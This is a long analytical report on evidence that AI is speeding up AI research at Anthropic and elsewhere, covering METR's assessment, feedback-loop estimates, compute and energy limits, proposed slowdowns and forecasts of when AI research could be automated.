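Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times the code would have more than doubled researchers' productivity under several standard economic models, if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. As a rough illustration, if code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times the code multiplies that output by 8^(1/3), or two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about conciseness is doubtful because an AI can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

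In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. According to its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would have to help as much as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

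There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and question framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR's previous research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. In a 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

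Self-reported speedups may also overstate how much AI increases the value of people's work. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on these fixes, so they were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

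AI may also be starting to help with decisions about research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest the next step. In November 2025, its best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time. By April 2026, this had risen to 64%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it only includes moments when they had chosen badly. Another Claude model also judged the suggestions. Still, newer models scored higher on the same test, which is some evidence of improvement.

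Most of this help still requires human involvement. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam describes an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end, under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year. Naam also cites OpenAI's report on research acceleration, in which its models finished 86% of the shortest tasks, those that would take a person under 15 minutes, without human help. This saves a lot of time, but a person still has to find and fix the failures.

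### A yardstick for the pace of progress

To tell whether the models themselves are improving faster, researchers need a measure that covers many years and many kinds of task. The most common one is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. On a plot of ECI scores over time, steady progress appears as a straight line, which gets steeper if progress accelerates.

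According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that METR's time horizon doubles with every five additional points. At 14 points a year, it would double about every 130 days, almost exactly the rate METR measured.

Two recent models have risen above this trend. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may have belonged to a new and larger tier of models, in which case Anthropic got a one-off benefit from using more compute. Anthropic may also have optimised the model for the benchmarks in its own version of the index. The second was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record. At the old rate, five points would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched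 that score about a week later.

Neither result shows that the line has become steeper. For the first few months, a one-time jump looks much like a lasting acceleration, and only later models can show which it was.

Revenue has the same kind of problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had necessarily sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

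### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR's staff examine unreleased models' scores, training compute figures, and forecasts for future models. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

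Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR found that the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

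The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October 2026. TheZvi points out that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and no other change. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. The unreleased models also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published alongside Claude Haiku 5.5.

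METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

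Some of the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration are public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described AI speeding up their own areas, and one told METR that people had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

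Most of the stronger evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to fit it together, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of it.

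### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times?

The public part of the analysis is also consistent with a much smaller speed-up. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned them less to benchmarks than its rivals had tuned theirs. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration is only Anthropic catching up on tests.

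Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord treats Mythos as the product of an unusually large training run, which would have brought a one-off gain, and measures the slope of the line with that gain removed. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were just the main evidence Anthropic let it publish. This is a fair reply, but accepting it means giving weight to evidence readers can't see.

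Three things make METR's figure more credible. METR had access to compute data that Ord lacked. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. And 80,000 Hours reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data. A speed-up of 1.4 would be a real change, since it would mean almost 17 months of progress in a year.

Nobody knows whether AI's progress on messier work has sped up as much as its progress on the tasks in the index, which a computer or another model can grade. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. But it also notes that the index has sometimes understated AI's growing real-world effect. For instance, scores in mathematics haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

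Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were becoming too easy. Within a few months, it said in its latest filing to go public that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

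Two years of progress in one year is still well short of compressing years into months, but achieving it through research labour alone would take a very large gain in productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that gain from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because training compute has kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers' productivity must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research has been using up easy ideas for months.

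That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement shouldn't count for much, because the poll was informal and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is one-third instead of one-half, the requirement becomes the cube, or 8 to 27 times.

METR's result also bears on whether a shortage of experimental compute will stop the loop. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output, which would make AI progress at most 1.5 times as fast. If AI has sped up Anthropic by more than that, either labour can replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has helped researchers get more out of each experiment. METR found no sign of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it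 isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### Can the loop keep itself going yet?

A company can progress faster with AI's help and still depend on a growing supply of people and chips. To test whether AI's contribution is big enough to do without that growth, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three numbers:

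return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, *r* in the standard growth model, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues take the effect of efficiency on capability from the ECI, where each 1% increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1% gain in efficiency does the same, and they define capability so that this gain in score counts as a 6.5% increase, which is an elasticity of 6.5.

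The effect of capability on research is the number nobody has measured properly. For the product to exceed 1, it must be at least

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% better. With a return of 1, improving algorithms by 15% also makes the next improvement 15% harder to find. So the better model has to make research at least about 15% more productive, or progress slows down.

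Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of how much a point has really been worth. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. If the staff's later claim of a fourfold gain is correct, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

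That is below 15%, so the loop would have needed to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam's September 2026 essay puts the shortfall at a factor of 5 to 10.

Two of the assumptions behind Cunningham and colleagues' figure are generous to AI, and changing them is enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's. The first is that engineers really became four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves think is very likely too high. The second is that a fourfold gain for engineers means four times the research. They note that it would usually mean less, because labour is only one of the inputs. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change and everything else stays the same:

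| Gain in researchers' productivity | Weight of labour in research | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) | How much stronger it must become | Lasting speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 times | ½ | 0.28 | 3.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | ⅓ | 0.19 | 5.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | ½ | 0.14 | 7.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | ⅓ | 0.09 | 10.7 times | 1.1 times |

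The last column follows from the same model. Suppose that the loop has a strength of ½, so each unit of progress leads to another half a unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Progress would therefore settle at twice its old pace, and not keep accelerating, as long as the numbers of people and chips kept growing at the usual rate. So METR could be right that Anthropic is going twice as fast, and Cunningham and colleagues could also be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

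METR's result is harder to reconcile with Naam's. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, and the gain lasts, the loop has a strength of about 0.4. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by at most a quarter. Naam could still be right if much of the current gain is temporary. A sudden improvement in coding agents would make progress very fast until researchers had used up the newly feasible ideas.

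The return to research is uncertain too. The figure of 1 relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of making a model. If research inputs were still growing at the same rate, this would raise the return to about 2.1 and the strength of the loop in the top row to 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research inputs have probably been growing faster, especially the compute that companies use to run coding agents, and that would bring the return back down.

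An average over 16 points can also hide a change along the way. If the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The polls at Anthropic also suggest this. If its staff really became twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October, and research output doubled too, the loop was already strong enough unless the newer model scored more than about five points higher.

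## Could money, electricity or law delay it past 2041?

While AI's help with research is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, anything that slows the supply of chips also delays an intelligence explosion. Companies or governments could also delay it deliberately.

A delay only matters here if it moves an explosion past the end of 2041. A five-year delay would move one due in 2031 to 2036, still before the deadline, but would move one due in 2038 to 2043. A lasting slowdown adds more delay the further off the explosion is. At half the pace, an explosion four years away would take eight years, and one eight years away would take sixteen.

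### Chips and the money to buy them

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

The leading AI companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows forever. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which will probably stop getting longer around 2027. Companies have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of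 it within five years.

After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling this spending every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, which is feasible only if AI has dramatically sped up the economy by then.

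Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, extra compute helps in two ways: companies can train bigger models, and they can run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The result is

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They then apply OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

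They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat for the biggest models. Two families are not much evidence. The model also assumes that research labour has no effect, which rules out a software explosion, so it can only describe the years before AI research is automated.

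The forecast was based on a time horizon that keeps doubling every seven months, but METR later put the doubling time at 131 days. The table below shows the same calculation at the faster rate, starting from 12 hours in early 2026, with each slowdown applied immediately. In the bottom row, spending stops growing, and compute grows only because a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Time horizon doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
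|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (OpenAI's recent rate) | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 2-fold | 262 days | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending) | 15 months | Late 2030 | 2035 |

Flat spending would delay the longest tasks by more than six years, but AI would still be able to do them well before 2041. However, METR's tasks are tidier than real research. If the calculation instead starts from tasks of about three hours in October 2026, roughly the level of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks, flat spending delays one-year tasks from 2030 to 2038. If full automation also needed much higher reliability, it could easily come after 2041.

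### Would investors keep paying?

Falling share prices in autumn 2026 gave some reason to doubt that AI spending will keep growing. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

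But AI companies could still raise money. On 19 November, two weeks after that day, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the current rate, though, that would cover only about a month of the world's investment in AI chips and data centres.

A crash would probably slow progress without stopping it. Companies would keep the chips they already had, and chips would keep getting better. A crash would delay an explosion less if AI could already do most AI research, because a software explosion needs no new chips.

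### Electricity

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

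The projection leaves little room for AI companies to keep growing at their recent rate. AI's share of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous power. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled two years in a row, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI alone would have 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

So either the IEA's projection is too low or growth will slow before 2030. In an earlier analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projected 950 terawatt-hours and expected the bottlenecks to be worst in the near term. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a power shortage seems more likely to delay an intelligence explosion by a few years than to last until 2041.

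### What AI companies have agreed to

No US law limits how fast a company may improve its AI, so the current restraints are voluntary. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continue in the meantime and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make its successors more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". AI companies have also agreed under a White House accord to develop common safety standards.

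These measures have caused delays of weeks or months. Stronger measures are still only proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* In July, more than 1,200 employees of four leading AI companies asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

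*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation including a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If an explosion were five model generations away, at one a year, 90-day waits would delay it by at most 15 months. The rule would matter more once an explosion had begun. If training took three months, a three-month wait would cut the pace from four generations a year to two, though older models could keep doing research during the wait.

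On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details still matter a lot. A limit might hold for many years if nobody could demonstrate the safeguards, or cause no delay if the tests were easy.

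OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training (lower is better). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens later in training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his best example. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. A perplexity limit could therefore have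 blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

This is a serious weakness if the aim is to slow an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers could keep improving everything that happens after initial training. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and tests of how much AI speeds up research.

### What governments could require

The strictest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), but it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development, and that Casar wants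 the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. To write that narrower ban, lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement when AI already writes most of the code.

Chan and colleagues propose less drastic rules. Governments could make companies report how far they have automated research, and could place independent auditors inside them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. They could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

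Anthropic has voluntarily let in outside evaluators, but the rest would need new law. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Better reporting wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion by itself, but a government that wanted to stop one would need to know it had started.

### Rivals and secrecy

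A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. According to WPXI, Amodei estimates that the leading US AI companies are usually only a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If he is right, one company could wait a few months without losing its lead, and the United States perhaps a year. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Amodei supports, might extend that a little. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks, but he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

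Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a company is holding back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run. The company also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Outsiders could see a slowdown in building data centres, but a software explosion could happen in existing ones, and companies use their newest models internally first.

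Limits on training compute might miss it too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and some took far fewer. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute allows increasingly capable models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

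An agreement between the United States and China would nevertheless be the restraint most likely to prevent an explosion before 2042, if both countries kept to it. The AI Futures Project has proposed slowing research so that superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date is within the fifteen-year window, but if the agreement spread the remaining progress evenly over those years, the world could reach superintelligence by 2041 without an intelligence explosion.

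## What dates and probabilities have been proposed?

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI or for the automation of AI research, and few give a probability for an intelligence explosion itself. The dates differ by decades. In 2026, the median expert on one large panel expected AGI around 2050, while a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

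### The record so far

In 1965, Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the century, but none did. In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several early polls of researchers. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. About one in six said 20 years, a period that ended in the early 1990s, and about one in five said 50, which ended in 2022. By contrast, at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of those who voted thought that machines able to simulate every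 aspect of human intelligence were over 50 years away or would never exist.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people about when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The largest group of respondents had attended conferences about AGI, so they were probably more optimistic than most researchers. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050. Müller and Bostrom also mention that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. In their full survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 27 years ahead.

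The computer scientist Oren Etzioni got a much more sceptical result in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that he had a single question sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. So 92.5% did not expect superintelligence before March 2041, which is almost the end of the fifteen-year window.

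But respondents could tick only one box. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving by 2041 would still have ticked "more than 25 years". The AI researcher Stuart Russell ticked that box, then co-wrote a reply to Etzioni arguing that experts do worry about AI causing an existential catastrophe.

### When will AI match people?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers so far, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published at six leading venues. They gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

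Some of these researchers' more specific forecasts have already been much too slow. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP about three years after the forecast. They also expected AI to take 19 years to become able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. That forecast could still be right, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 could not do this reliably.

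The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

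Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, then gave a date assuming this would happen. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. Quoting only the date makes AGI seem closer than the panel thinks. Because the experts gave AGI an 80% chance this century, their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Their conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point at about 2057.

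*AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander expects AGI much earlier. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

None of the three forecasts gives a probability for 2041, but drawing a straight line between the published dates gives a rough one:

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What AI must be able to do | Chance by 2041 |
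|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work, better than 90% of professionals | About 24% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | About 66% |

In the first two rows, the researchers gave a higher probability to AI doing every task, including physical ones, than the panel gave to AI doing office work. The researchers' number should be lower, because their milestone is harder and they answered more than two years before the panel, when AI was far weaker. The two groups contain different people, but a gap in this direction suggests that neither number is accurate to within 10 or 20 percentage points.

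The panel's short-term forecasts also look too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel did, especially since the survey came before the mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. It doesn't show that the panel's date is wrong, because AGI requires much more than completing long software tasks.

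### When will AI do AI research?

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 30%.

He argues that AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of this. On a benchmark where an agent reproduces a published paper's results using the paper's own code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a training program for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

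AI agents were worse than people at giving small models their final stages of training. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51% for versions trained by people. Clark gave only a 30% chance for 2027 because he thought AI had not yet shown the creativity that some research requires. If no model can build its successor by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

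This is a much clearer commitment than most forecasts make, though Clark could be right without AI progress getting any faster.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario put the intelligence explosion in 2027 because that was the single most likely year according to its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had already slipped to 2028 before publication, as Astral Codex Ten explained at the time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. Every revision in 2026 has moved the dates earlier:

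| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones get harder between August and November, so the last shift is bigger than it looks.

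The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had also estimated that AI must be able to do three-year tasks before it can replace a company's programmers. He lowered that to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method based on how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain over working without AI was itself doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

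log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. If AI currently makes engineers just 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date slips only to spring 2030. Doubling the growth period to ten months would delay it by about as much. Both calculations assume the trend continues at the same rate until AI has taken over coding completely.

METR's report on Anthropic led to the biggest revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

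METR's estimate surprised them. They calculated that it implied AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of extending the new trend, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

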